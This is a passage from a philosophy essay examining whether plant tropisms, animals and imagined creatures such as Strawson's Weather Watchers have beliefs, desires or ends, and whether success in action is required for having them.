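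Beckermann and Bennett disagree about a case Bennett imagines, in which animals have evolved a huge number of finely adjusted instincts but cannot learn. These animals get what they need in many ways and from many clues, so they satisfy the unity condition, and Bennett is willing to explain their behaviour by their goals. But if one of the instincts stopped getting an animal what it needs, the animal would go on following it, as the bug in the air goes on turning its wheels. The animals have no mechanism that chooses a movement for its likely result, so by Beckermann's third condition they do not want anything.

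### Sehon on plants

In *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, Scott Sehon (2008) argues that when we have two theories of an agent, it is unreasonable to believe the one on which the agent is significantly less rational. On the better theory, the agent's behaviour suits its goals, and those goals have some value for it. Sehon also considers what the agent would have done in slightly different circumstances. When someone tells an embarrassing story about him, he blushes, and this might happen to serve some purpose of his. But he would have blushed even if it served none, so he does not blush in order to achieve a goal.

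Agents also need a complex set of goals, which Sehon calls "a life". A rock would count as perfectly rational if we said that its only goal was to obey the laws of physics. But it is unclear why obeying them would be of value to a rock, and a single goal of this kind is not complex enough to be a life.

Meacham reports in *Do Plants Have Goals?* (2018) that Sehon's book *Teleological Realism* (2005) compares a plant turning toward the sun with other cases, including a rock on the ground, a heat-seeking missile, a spider crossing its web and a person going to the kitchen. Sehon says that "we are not comfortable" with treating the plant as an agent aiming at a goal. Meacham replies that his wife, a gardener, would be comfortable with it, and that the intuitions of a philosophy professor like Sehon may not be typical of people in general.

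This is a fair reply to an appeal to comfort, but Sehon can also use the tests in the 2008 paper. The seedling in air without carbon dioxide still bends toward the lamp. If light is valuable to it only for making sugar, its bending is like the blush, which would happen whether or not it did any good. The requirement of a complex set of goals is harder to apply. A bending stem has at most one or two goals, but a whole plant also takes in water, competes with its neighbours and defends itself against insects. Sehon would have to explain why this is not a simple kind of life.

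### Wasps, plovers and the correction of mistakes

Okrent treats plants as acting for ends, so he needs something more to distinguish agents with beliefs and desires. In a note to *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, he says that, roughly, these agents, unlike plants and wasps, can act flexibly, in unique ways, when conditions vary or are new to them, and can respond to their mistakes as mistakes by correcting them.

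The best-known evidence that a simple mechanism explains wasps' behaviour is a story about *Sphex*, a digger wasp that stocks its burrow with paralysed crickets. The wasp drags a cricket to the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes back out for the cricket. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away during the inspection. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again. Fabre repeated this forty times, and the wasp never took the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett later made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent until someone interferes with it.

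Fred Keijzer traced the history of the experiment in *The Sphex Story* (2013) and found that the results had been mixed from the start. In another colony, Fabre saw wasps stop inspecting the burrow after two or three interruptions and drag the cricket directly in. Later experimenters also found that wasps varied. A wasp that skips the inspection has stopped doing something that wasn't working, which looks like correcting a mistake. The story is therefore poor evidence that wasps fail Okrent's criterion, though the criterion may still be right.

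The piping plover, a small shorebird that nests on the ground, shows more clearly what flexibility might involve. When a predator comes near its nest, a plover may drag one wing as if it were broken and move away, drawing the predator after it. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau tested this with human intruders. The plovers watched the intruder while moving, and if the intruder stopped following, they often came closer and started again. They also reacted more strongly to people who had earlier walked up to the nest than to people who had passed at a distance. A simple rule linking the sight of an intruder to a dragging wing would not predict these responses.

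A snapdragon shoot that swings past the vertical and then returns will overshoot again for the same reason if someone tips the pot over again next week, even though its return might also look like the correction of a mistake. Bennett gives a useful account of correction when he describes what his unlearning animals lack. An animal that can learn will drop a response that has started to fail and add others that it discovers by chance. There is no good evidence that seedlings do this, unless the disputed pea experiments turn out to be right.

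### Whether these tests mark a boundary or a degree

Most of these tests allow for degrees, and Bennett says explicitly that his does. Under his condition, attributing beliefs and desires is wrong where one mechanism accounts for the whole pattern, appropriate where there are thousands, and "permissible but not very good" in between. Okrent's criterion also allows for degrees, since conditions can be more or less novel and an animal may correct some mistakes but not others. Sehon argues that people act freely to the extent that we can make rational sense of what they do, and that children become free agents gradually. If so, it would be odd for agency itself to begin all at once.

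An animal might also pass in some contexts and fail in others. Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals* that animals can occupy "islands of practical rationality", meaning that they can have reasons for acting in particular contexts without being able to use the same information everywhere. A plover might reason about intruders near its nest and about nothing else. Hurley still requires that an animal be able to make mistakes and that its reasons be coherent, so a single fixed response is not enough even in one context.

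Beckermann's third condition looks most like a boundary, because a system either compares possible movements by their results or does not. Systems that do can still differ greatly, from one that compares three movements to one that plans a journey.

Even if belief comes in degrees, the seedling doesn't automatically have a little of it. Its bend toward the lamp scores zero on Bennett's unity condition, because one rule covers it, and zero on Beckermann's third condition. A whole plant may score slightly above zero on the unity condition because it gets light in several ways, so there is a better case for attributing a minimal belief or desire to the plant than to the bending stem.

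None of these tests measures how often a system succeeds. Bennett's animals without learning would do very well until their surroundings changed, as seedlings do in ordinary daylight. Conversely, an animal could satisfy the unity condition without ever finding food, if it looked in a hundred different ways on good but misleading evidence. So a defender of the success requirement can use one of these tests to exclude the seedling, but will need a separate argument for requiring success.

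## The objection that a tropism represents nothing

Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnetic crystals that line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field, which helps it swim to the oxygen-poor water it needs. Morgan (2018) points out in *Mindless accuracy* that we can explain how the crystals help without saying that they represent anything. They turn the cell the way a compass needle turns, so we need only mention their magnetism. A system can therefore reliably succeed in reaching something without representing it.

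This suggests a second objection to reading a tropism as a minimal belief and desire. A belief is about something and can be false, so a believer needs inner states that represent how things are. If uneven growth brings a seedling to the light much as magnetism brings the bacteria to their water, reaching the light is not evidence that the seedling has beliefs. Even a plant with many tropisms would have no beliefs if none of them involved a representation.

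Someone who favours the minimal reading can reply that the seedling's phototropins seem to put it in an inner state that can be mistaken, since they indicate where the light is and an optical fibre can make them indicate it wrongly. Jerry Fodor, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge and Mohan Matthen all require something more for representation, but they disagree about what it is.

### Properties that figure in no law

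Fodor wanted to explain human behavior by mental representations without attributing them to single-celled organisms. In *Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations* (1986), he argues that such organisms respond only to properties that figure in laws of nature. If a cell turns away from bright light, a law connects the brightness with the turning, and we can explain the turning without supposing that the cell represents the light.

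People also respond to properties that appear in no scientific law. Fodor's example is the property of being a crumpled shirt. Crumpled shirts can be white cotton or blue silk, yet anyone can pick one out of a pile of laundry. According to Fodor, a person detects properties that do appear in laws, such as colours and edges, and infers from them that this is a crumpled shirt. The inference requires an inner state that stands for the shirt.

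The seedling fails this test. It responds to the difference in blue light between the two sides of its stem, and blue light figures in the laws of chemistry. It probably wouldn't bend toward a strong red lamp instead of a weak blue one, as it should if it were responding to which side is the better place for leaves, a property that probably figures in no law.

However, the test is hard to apply to a single state. Heat figures in laws, yet a cook can believe that a pan is hot, so Fodor has to say that a creature that can respond to some properties that don't figure in laws can also represent ones that do. The test may also be circular. If Fodor is right about the shirt, every response to it starts with responses to colours and edges, so a physiologist might explain the whole response by those alone. We would then need to know that the person was making an inference before we could say that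 she was responding to the shirt as such. This matters little for the seedling, because botanists know most of the steps between the light and the bending, and none of them looks like an inference.

### Meaning that explains what the system does

In *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999), Dretske argues that a system is an agent only if the meaning of its inner states explains what it does. It is not enough for a state to have a meaning and cause behaviour. In his example, a soprano sings a high note and a glass shatters. Her words mean something, but the glass would have broken whatever they meant.

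He thinks that learning can make this happen. Suppose a bird eats an orange and black butterfly, becomes ill and avoids similar butterflies from then on. Seeing orange and black wings now puts the bird in a state that makes it turn away. The state has this effect because it earlier accompanied a poisonous meal, so what the state indicated helps to explain what it now does.

The phototropins in a seedling also indicate something, and natural selection presumably favoured plants in which they caused a bend toward the light. But on Dretske's view, selection explains why there are plants like this, not why this plant works as it does. Similarly, if a choir admits only people who can reach a high C, the audition explains why everyone in the choir can reach it, but not why Maria can. The seedling bends left because of the genes it inherited, not because of anything light has done for it during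 its life.

The comparison with the choir is open to question. An audition selects among people who can already sing, whereas natural selection also affects which combinations of genes arise for later plants to inherit. The past usefulness of bending toward light may therefore be part of why this seedling bends. Dretske's own 1988 theory, as Morgan explains, allows a state to become a representation if either selection or learning recruits it to control behaviour because of what it indicates. So the seedling might represent light by Dretske's standards and still not be an agent.

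If the disputed pea experiments had held up, the peas would have come close to meeting Dretske's condition. The fan would have come to steer their growth because it had signalled light earlier in their lives. On present evidence, no seedling meets the condition, but many computer programs do. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that Dretske's criteria cover systems trained by supervised learning, in which a program learns to match answers people have given it. A program that learns to label photographs of birds would be an agent by this standard. Butlin thinks that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, because this training is sensitive to the effects of a system's outputs. If he is right, learning to respond selectively is not enough for agency, though it may be necessary.

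### Burge on accuracy, and the plant's clock

Burge is less interested in where a state came from than in whether we need to call it accurate or inaccurate to explain what it does. According to a review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, he accepts that anatomy and physiology show a continuum from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision. But he holds that perception marks a "cut in nature". Sims reports in *A Continuum of Intentionality* that Burge tentatively extends perception as far as arachnids, the group that includes spiders.

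Burge relies on perceptual constancy. When someone sees a plate from the side, it casts an oval image on her retina, but she sees a round plate. A tilted circle and an upright oval can cast the same image, so psychologists have to explain how the visual system usually gets the shape right. They refer to accuracy in their explanations because it is what they are trying to explain.

A weak lamp nearby and a strong lamp far away can deliver the same amount of blue light to a seedling's stem from the same direction, and the seedling will then bend in the same way. The mechanism does not calculate the lamp's brightness or distance. We can explain the bend by the light on the stem, so the question of whether the seedling has got anything right about the lamp does not seem to arise.

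Morgan objects that some other states of plants pass Burge's test. Plant cells contain circadian clocks, networks of chemical reactions that repeat about every 24 hours and use light and heat to stay synchronized with the day. The clock of *Lavatera*, a flowering plant in the mallow family, allows it to turn its leaves during the night to face the sunrise. The clock of thale cress helps it produce chemical defences at the time of day when insects are most likely to attack. Biologists explain these benefits partly by the clocks' accuracy. If a cress plant's clock ran six hours late, its defences would peak after the danger had passed.

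Morgan assumes that plants have no minds, and concludes that a system can have states whose accuracy is explanatory without having a mind. He adds that even digital cameras have constancies in Burge's sense. He suggests looking for a distinctively psychological kind of representation in how brains combine several senses in one spatial framework that the whole animal can use.

If Morgan is right about the clocks, plants contain some representations, but the tropism still might not involve one. A clock keeps running when the sun is down, so it can stand in for the sun's position. The phototropins don't keep track of a lamp that has gone off. The clock may affect how strongly a seedling responds to a lamp, but the lamp determines which way it bends.

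### Sensing without perceiving

In *Plants Sense. But Only Animals Perceive*, Matthen accepts that plants have real sensory systems and that these can represent external conditions. He once argued that a state represents whatever it has the function of detecting. On that view, the starch-filled grains in a shoot's cells help represent gravity, which is outside the plant. But a state can represent something external without representing it as external. Matthen holds that a creature perceives a thing only if it senses the thing as distinct from itself, and that no plant does this.

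Nothing in a Venus flytrap needs to stand for an insect or the insect's location, although the plant seems to be a counterexample because it closes on insects and digests them. Matthen shows how it could do this with three rules. A touch on one of its trigger hairs puts the trap into an alert state. A second touch during that state snaps the trap shut. If no second touch comes within about 20 seconds, the alert state fades. The trap can therefore distinguish two quick touches from a single touch, which is usually enough to catch an insect.

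Matthen contrasts this with a 1946 experiment by Edward Tolman and his colleagues. They taught rats to reach food by a roundabout route through a maze, then replaced the maze with a set of straight paths leading in many directions. The rats ran to the food, or close to it, along a path they had never used. They seem to have remembered where the food was relative to their starting point. Matthen argues that animals need this ability because they travel to things they cannot currently sense. A seedling stays where it is and needs only a difference between the two sides of its stem to bend toward a lamp.

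Perception may not require distinguishing a source from its effect on the body. In a discussion on The Brains Blog, Chauncey Maher observes that taste and touch don't seem to do this on their own, though we usually count them as ways of perceiving. A belief can also be about the believer's own state. A man can believe that he is hungry, and a seedling that sensed only itself might likewise have a belief about its stem.

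On this reply, the seedling still has a belief, but only about the stem. As the case of the optical fibre showed, such a belief would hardly ever be false, so it would lose the possibility of error that made it look like a belief.

### Whether plant cognition is a figure of speech

Many botanists say that plants learn, choose and decide. Fred Adams argues in *Cognition wars* (2018) that this is harmless as a metaphor but false if meant literally. He compares a plant that folds its leaves in the cold to a garage door with a sensor that stops it from closing on a car. Both use information to control what they do, but, he writes, "the plant thinks not, cognizes not". According to Sims, Adams's argument depends on the premise that cognition requires states with conceptual content, the kind a person has when she thinks of something as a car. Adams thinks plants have no such states and so concludes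 that they have no cognition.

Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, in *Are plants cognitive?*, reply that plants do much more than garage doors. In one experiment they describe, each pea plant had roots in two pots, one with a steady supply of nutrients and the other with a varying supply. When the steady supply met the plant's needs, the plant grew more roots in that pot. When the steady supply was too low for the plant to survive, the plant grew more roots in the other pot, as though it were gambling.

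In another experiment, researchers simulated different kinds of neighbours around creeping cinquefoil, a plant that spreads by runners. When the neighbours were dense but short enough to outgrow, the plants grew upward. When the neighbours were dense and too tall to outgrow, the plants grew larger leaves, which help in shade. When the neighbours were tall but sparse, the plants sent out longer runners, which can reach better-lit ground.

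This is good evidence that plants combine information in useful ways, but it doesn't show that they represent nutrients or neighbours. The cinquefoil had no real neighbours, so something in the simulation, probably the pattern of light, was enough to produce the responses. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo also admit that simple rules might explain some of the behaviour they describe. For example, a root might turn away from salt just because its response to salt overrides its response to gravity. They say that if plants worked only this way, the comparison with animals would seem unjustified.

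They have a better argument against Adams's reasoning about anticipation. He agrees that anticipating events would be a sign of cognition, but denies that *Lavatera* anticipates the sunrise in the relevant sense, since that would involve representing the future. They object that he confuses the question of whether the plant anticipates the sunrise with the question of what mechanism explains this. Some theories of cognition do without representations, so requiring them from the start assumes that those theories are false.

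A theory of cognition without representations may allow plants to be cognitive, but it would not make them believers, because beliefs require representations. Adams and his critics could then agree about belief and disagree only about how widely to use the word "cognition".

Sims accepts Adams's view that cognition requires states that are about something, but denies that their content has to be conceptual. He places these states on a continuum according to how far into the future their content reaches. The night-time movements of *Lavatera* would rank above a seedling's response to a lamp that is already shining. He adds that even if every organism has some states of this kind, they need not drive everything it does. On his view, then, a plant could be cognitive in some ways and still have a tropism that is not cognitive.

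### Ends without beliefs

A seedling that represents too little to have beliefs might still have ends and be more than a mechanism. Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, thinks that people deny this because they assume that agency requires cognition, which forces them to class bacteria as either automata or thinkers. He argues that bacteria are neither, since they adapt too well to be automata but lack a thinker's open-ended ability to respond to reasons. He calls them adaptive agents, meaning that they can respond to what their surroundings offer them, and he holds that this kind of agency comes in degrees.

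Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, also separates agency from perception and belief. He counts a paramecium's swimming and eating as actions, though he doesn't think it perceives anything, but he does not extend this to the seedling. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, notes that for Burge plants do not even show behaviour, which is not how biologists use the word. Applying the middle view to plants therefore requires a broader notion of agency than his. Okrent's notion is broader, since he says that plants act for ends without having beliefs or desires. Bianchi (2025) reaches a similar position in *Plant Actions?*, a survey of the literature on plant agency, finding beliefs and desires hard to defend for plants but taking goal-directed plant behaviour seriously.

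Research on infants suggests that people can think about ends without thinking about beliefs. Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, describes an experiment in which one-year-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. The researchers then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across, which suggests that the jump surprised them because they expected the circle to take an efficient route to its goal. To form this expectation, they needed to consider only the goal, the movement and the actual obstacle, not what the circle might believe about it. This shows that the concept of an end is simpler than the concept of belief. It doesn't show that everything we apply the concept to has ends, since the circles had none.

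The middle view therefore needs an account of which things have ends. Burge says that an action is coordinated behaviour of the whole organism, "issuing from the individual's central behavioral capacities". He means this to include a paramecium's eating but exclude shivering and coughing. In large animals, the central capacities are roughly those that the central nervous system controls. Pollon asks what they could be in a single cell. The obvious candidate for controlling them is the nucleus, but it helps to regulate nearly everything a cell does, so all of the cell's behaviour would count as action. Requiring more direct control would exclude some of Burge's own examples, such as single-celled algae, which steer toward or away from light mainly by means of the cell membrane.

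Pollon concludes that no evidence could refute Burge's account, because one can always interpret "central" to fit whichever behaviours one already regards as actions. Burge does say he is offering a rough description guided by examples, not a definition. That is a reasonable way to start, but it doesn't settle disputed examples like the seedling. Charles Darwin wrote that the tip of a root "acts like the brain of one of the lower animals". Someone who took this seriously could call the root tip central and conclude that roots act, while someone else could conclude that a shoot has no centre because it senses light all along its growing part.

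Pollon's own proposal is easier to test. He holds that the simplest agents balance several needs and move themselves toward the place that is best for them overall. A seedling balances gravity against light, but it doesn't move from place to place, so on his view it is not an agent. It is unclear why moving from place to place should matter so much to having an end, since a seedling gets more light by bending just as surely as an alga does by swimming.

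In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne object to attributing agency to all organisms. They mainly dispute the idea that agency explains goal-directed behaviour in a way that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can. They argue that there are only two kinds of goal-directedness. One is adaptation, which natural selection explains, and the other involves mentally representing a goal, which few animals can do. They conclude that a general notion of agency has nothing left to explain.

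They also argue that we cannot infer an organism's goals from what it reliably tends to do. Plants and animals tend toward death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, but death is not their goal. They are not persuaded that bacteria must have a little agency because human agency evolved gradually, since the wingless ancestors of birds could not fly a little. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), DiFrisco repeats the worry that talk of agency attributes a hidden self-awareness to all living things.

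This criticism seems right about agency as an extra cause, but the middle view doesn't require one. Its defenders can say that a seedling bends for the sake of light because bending helped its ancestors get light. DiFrisco and Gawne accept such appeals to adaptation. They would object to calling the seedling an agent, but what we call it doesn't affect whether it has beliefs. Explanations that mention goals can also be useful, because they can be shorter than step-by-step ones and can suggest how something might work (Bourrat and Barron 2026, *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*).

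### Success and ends

The success requirement combines the claim that a system has ends only if it mostly succeeds with the claim that it has beliefs and desires only if it mostly succeeds. The middle view separates these claims, so someone who holds it could accept the first and reject the second. Success might help to explain why a plant's bending is for the sake of light, while belief might depend on something else, such as learning or perceiving things as separate from oneself.

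A defender of the success requirement could try to argue from the first claim to the second. Steward agrees with Davidson that we can literally attribute beliefs and desires only to an agent. If every agent has ends, and only things that mostly succeed have ends, then only things that mostly succeed have beliefs. Success would then be necessary for belief even though it does nothing to give a belief its content.

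The weak step is the inference from having ends to achieving them. If ends come from natural selection, as DiFrisco and Gawne suggest, the success that matters is that of an organism's ancestors. They describe insects that lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently taking the shiny surface for water. Suppose all the insects of this kind in a city do this and all the eggs dry out. Egg-laying still has the end of producing young, because it produced young in earlier generations. An insect can therefore have this end even if neither it nor any of its neighbours ever achieves it.

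Observers, by contrast, usually have to work out an organism's ends from what it does. Steward suggests that infants' ability to recognise goals works properly only with things that are good at achieving their goals. If a robot gets stuck at every small obstacle, it is hard to tell what it is aiming at. This supports the evidential reading of the success requirement, as applied to ends.

Burge's account gives another reason not to base belief on success. As Sims explains, Burge holds that the conditions under which a perception is accurate differ from those under which the organism survives. The rabbit that runs from every rustle is often wrong about foxes but does well anyway. A defender of the success requirement who thinks success matters to belief as well as to ends would have to show that a state can't represent a fox unless acting on it usually works.

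## Believers and desirers who never succeed

The rabbit that runs from every rustle usually gets away, although it is usually wrong in thinking a fox is there. The opposite case is a creature that is right about its surroundings but never gets what it wants. If such a creature could have beliefs and desires, success would not be necessary for having them. Philosophers have described several candidates, but some of them are quite successful, and few count against every version of the success requirement.

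### A cat at an empty mousehole

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that purposeful behaviour is behaviour directed at reaching some relation to an object, as a homing torpedo is directed at hitting a ship. Israel Scheffler objected in 1959 that a cat can crouch at an empty mousehole in order to catch a mouse. The cat's behaviour is purposeful, but the object the definition requires does not exist. This became known as the problem of the missing goal-object.

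In *Teleology, Intentionality and Acting for Reasons*, Okrent requires only that most acts succeed, so a single failed wait at a mousehole is not a counterexample. If every mousehole in the house is empty and the cat waits at them 300 times over its life, it still seems right to say that each time it was waiting for a mouse. But most of the cat's acts succeed, since it also finds its way to the holes, keeps still when it means to, and eats from a bowl in the kitchen. The example therefore shows that a particular desire can go unsatisfied for a lifetime, but not that a creature could have desires if nothing it did ever worked.

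### Pain that nobody shows

Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, attacked the view that statements about the mind entail statements about behaviour. He imagined a community of super-spartans, who have trained themselves never to wince, scream or sweat when in pain. They still report their pains in calm, pleasant voices. After millions of years, their children are born with the same attitude. The super-super-spartans suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may still think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam concludes that someone's being in pain entails nothing about behaviour, not even about how people in pain normally behave.

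Super-super-spartans presumably want to scream and never do, but they have a stronger desire to hide their pain. They always satisfy that desire, so they easily meet Okrent's requirement. They count against the narrower claim that each desire must lead to behaviour that satisfies it, and against the idea that success must be discernible. A visitor who saw only calm people could not tell from their behaviour that they were succeeding at anything difficult.

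### Agents whose acts all fail

We can test Okrent's version by imagining a man whose constant bad luck makes him fail even at small things. He reaches for a glass and the shelf collapses, he turns a tap and the handle comes off, and he sets out for the door and slips. All his life, four out of five of even his smallest acts go wrong, and a neighbour keeps him alive by feeding him. He doesn't mostly succeed, however one counts his acts. Yet he reaches for the glass because he is thirsty and can see it there, and anyone watching could tell what he was after. He also meets Cherniak's requirement, since he attempts actions that suit his beliefs and desires.

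A creature could also fail because it has too little time. Suppose an exact duplicate of Nora comes into existence by chance in a hallway. It seems to want tea and to believe there is some behind the door. Its only act is to reach for the handle, but it falls apart before touching it, having existed for one minute.

Many people, though not all, would say that the duplicate had a desire during that minute. Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined lightning creating a copy of him in a swamp, denied that the copy would have any thoughts, because it had never encountered the things its thoughts would have to be about. His reason doesn't depend on success, since a copy that got everything it reached for on its first day would lack the same history.

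Others cannot act at all. A woman paralysed from birth, for example, might learn her family's language by listening and hope each evening that they will play a certain song. Unlike the recently paralysed person discussed earlier, she has no past successes. If they play the song, her desire is satisfied, but she hasn't succeeded at anything, because nothing she did brought it about.

A brain in a vat is a less clear case of failure. Suppose scientists grow a human brain in a vat and connect it to a computer that supplies the signals a body would. When the brain tries to lift a cup, the computer sends back the feeling of lifting one. If the brain wants to lift a real cup, it always fails. But Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had always lived this way could not think about real trees, and his argument would apply to cups too. If the brain's thoughts are about simulated cups, it succeeds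 as often as anyone. The case would be a better counterexample if the computer ignored the brain's outgoing signals, because the brain would then see a cup and never manage to lift it.

### The Weather Watchers

The paralysed woman and the brain might both act if someone repaired them, but the Weather Watchers in Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994) have nothing to repair. They live rooted to the ground on a planet and are deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they conceive of an objective world in space. But they are "constitutionally incapable of any sort of behavior" (quoted in Atheist Ethicist, *On Desire 2018. Part 19*, 2018), and they are not even disposed to behave. A Weather Watcher may hope for rain and be delighted when it comes, but it can't do anything to bring it about.

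Strawson means overt, public behaviour, which Milligan contrasts with doing mental arithmetic. A Weather Watcher could presumably try to remember yesterday's clouds, or to work out when a storm will arrive, and succeed. So a defender of the success requirement could accept that these creatures have beliefs and desires and say that they succeed at mental tasks. This would be a large change to Okrent's view, because remembering clouds does not help a Weather Watcher stay alive. It would also leave the desire for rain unexplained, since remembering things successfully does not make that desire about rain.

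Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker (2017), in *Desires Without Guises*, deny that the Weather Watchers have desires. They hold that a desire is a disposition to act, and that someone desires a thing only if there is at least one kind of act that they do not think useless for getting it. The first claim excludes the Weather Watchers, but it is the claim the example was meant to test. The second, as stated, does not exclude them, because a Weather Watcher that had never wondered whether humming brings rain would not think humming useless.

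Strawson himself credits them with minds because they have experiences. He defines a mental being as one capable of experience, and he argues that sorting shapes need not involve a mental ability. A machine with a round hole and a square hole can sort discs from squares without having any mental ability. Even if a creature could hear, its sorting would not be a mental ability if it used an arrangement of holes like the machine's. But Strawson says of his central idea that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument", so someone who doesn't share the intuition has little reason to give up the success requirement.

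Strawson's claim that wanting is tied to pleasure is also open to question. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that the Weather Watchers refute the view that wanting is a disposition to act, but finds little argument for tying it to pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think someone could want to do her duty and take no pleasure in it.

The Weather Watchers could also have desires on a theory that does not link desire to pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Timothy Schroeder holds that an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning. A Weather Watcher could therefore desire rain if each shower strengthened its habit of attending to the signs that preceded it. On this theory, even a creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires. The encyclopedia acknowledges that this is likely to seem outlandish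 to anyone who starts from the ordinary idea of desire, which connects it closely with action.

### Wishes that no act could serve

Ordinary people also have desires they can do nothing about. Someone can wish that they had never been born, or that pi were a rational number. The Stanford Encyclopedia's most awkward example is a person who wants a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do. If lobbying the committee changed its decision, the person would not get what they wanted.

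Defenders of action-based theories often reply that these are wishes, not true desires. Milligan accepts that this reply is tempting for idle thoughts about distant planets, but points out that grief involves wanting a dead person back, which is not an idle thought. Grieving people may be disposed to do many things, but not things that would bring the person back.

Milligan also argues that a desire that looks idle can have a "borrowed seriousness". In one example, a man's best friend has written a paper arguing that a strange substance on a distant planet is really water. The man wants his friend to be right, and because he understands the paper, he wants the substance to be water. He can't affect whether it is, and he might never have cared about the planet otherwise. He need not feel any frustration, so there may be nothing he is disposed to do about it.

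The distinction between wishes and desires also has the odd result that a desire can become a mere wish without any change in the person who has it. Suppose Nora wants her brother to pass his driving test. On Monday she can help him practise. By noon on Tuesday the test is over, but he hasn't phoned yet. She still wants him to have passed, and nothing in her changed when the test ended. But if only a state that could lead to success is a desire, hers became a mere wish at that moment.

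Atheist Ethicist makes a similar point against Döring and Eker, who also hold that nobody desires what they think is already the case. If a person stops acting because they think they have what they want, and starts again when they find they have lost it, the simpler explanation is that they desired it throughout. A desire can last without producing action, just as a magnetic field remains when someone breaks the compass that was detecting it.

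None of this refutes Okrent, since Nora succeeds at most of what she does. But wishes about the past do count against theories, such as Stalnaker's, that define each desire by the actions that would satisfy it. Nora knows she can't change the test result, so in a world where all her beliefs were true, nothing she did would satisfy her wish.

### Success in normal conditions

The cat and the super-super-spartans already meet a requirement of overall success, so the replies matter most for the cases in the table. Each of the three columns gives a version of the requirement, and "no" means the creature could not have beliefs or desires under that version.

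| Case | Its own acts mostly succeed | Its acts would mostly succeed in normal conditions | Members of its kind mostly succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with constant bad luck | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duplicate of Nora that lasts a minute | No | Yes | Only if it counts as human |
| Woman paralysed from birth | No | Only if normal conditions include working nerves | Yes |
| Brain in a vat that ignores its signals | No | Only if normal conditions include a body | Yes, if we count it as human |
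| Weather Watchers | No | Only if normal conditions include limbs their species never had | No |

The conditional version handles bad luck well if its conditions are external, such as sound shelves and dry floors. Stalnaker's condition, that the agent's beliefs be true, gives the wrong result if the unlucky man has learned to expect failure. He reaches for the glass even though he is convinced that the shelf will collapse. In a world where that belief is true, he doesn't get his drink, so the definition seems to imply that he doesn't want one, unless we say that he only thinks failure likely.

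For the paralysed woman, the conditions have to include changes in her. Milligan thinks that paralysed people have dispositions to act, and that being unable to act on them is part of what frustrates them. This is plausible for someone who used to walk. But repairing this woman's nerves would not enable her to reach for a radio, because she has never learned to control an arm. She would also need months of practice, and she already has the desire for the song.

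The Weather Watchers would need more than practice to become agents. Strawson argues that the conditions in which a thing would show a disposition cannot include turning it into an agent. Milligan is disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*. Without Strawson's limit, a pile of the same chemicals as his body would also have this disposition, since it would applaud if someone arranged it the way he is arranged.

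A defender could answer that a creature with thoughts is much closer to an agent than a pile of chemicals is, and that giving it limbs is more like untying a seedling from a stake. But the tied seedling already has the growing tissue that would bend it toward the lamp. A Weather Watcher has nothing that would move a limb one way when it hoped for rain and another way when it hoped for sun. Whoever attached the limbs would have to decide how its hopes would move them.

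Milligan also says the conditions must not include changes in what the agent believes to be desirable, or in which acts it believes would help. Otherwise we could say that Gandhi was disposed to commit mass murder, since he would have tried to if he had come to think it desirable and thought he had the opportunity. The limit on changes in beliefs about desirability seems right, but the limit on changes in beliefs about means is too strict. Suppose Nora doesn't know there is a tin of tea at the back of the cupboard, but would fetch it if someone told her. By Milligan's rule, she is not yet disposed to fetch it, only disposed to acquire that disposition.

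Milligan defends the distinction by arguing that someone disposed to do wrong is morally worse than someone who might become so disposed. According to Milligan, some commentators on Strawson, including Smith (1998) in *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers*, regard the distinction as a quibble. It does seem to be one in Nora's case, since people who want tea fetch it when told where it is.

Even wishes about the past come with dispositions to act, if we count what a person would do if she had different beliefs about means. Nora would say a magic word if she thought it would change her brother's result. But the word would not work, so this gives her only a disposition to try. She could succeed only in a world where people could alter the past, and those are hardly normal conditions.

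### Success of the kind

Another reply is that a creature that never succeeds can have beliefs and desires because others of its kind succeed. The model for this comes from David Lewis's *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980). Lewis imagined a madman whose pain is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach and makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. He doesn't mind the pain and does nothing to prevent it. Lewis says that the madman is in pain because he is in the state that injuries usually cause in people and that usually makes them groan and try to get away. The state counts as pain because of its usual role in a population, even if it doesn't have that role in him.

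We can say the same about desire. When the paralysed woman hopes for the song, her brain is in a state that would lead most people to turn on a radio and usually get what they wanted. So her state is a desire, even though it leads to no action in her case. This account avoids the difficulty about practice, because it doesn't matter what she would do if someone repaired her nerves. It also fits Okrent's definition of acting for a goal, which is about what organisms of a type typically do.

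A drawback of this defence is that whether she wants anything depends on other people. If a disease spread until nearly everyone was born paralysed and looked after by machines, the woman herself would be the same as before, but her kind would no longer mostly succeed. The defender could count everyone who has ever lived, so that she would still count as having desires for a long time. But her desire for the song would then depend on what people who died centuries ago achieved. Followers of Millikan may accept this, since they already think that history determines what a state is for.

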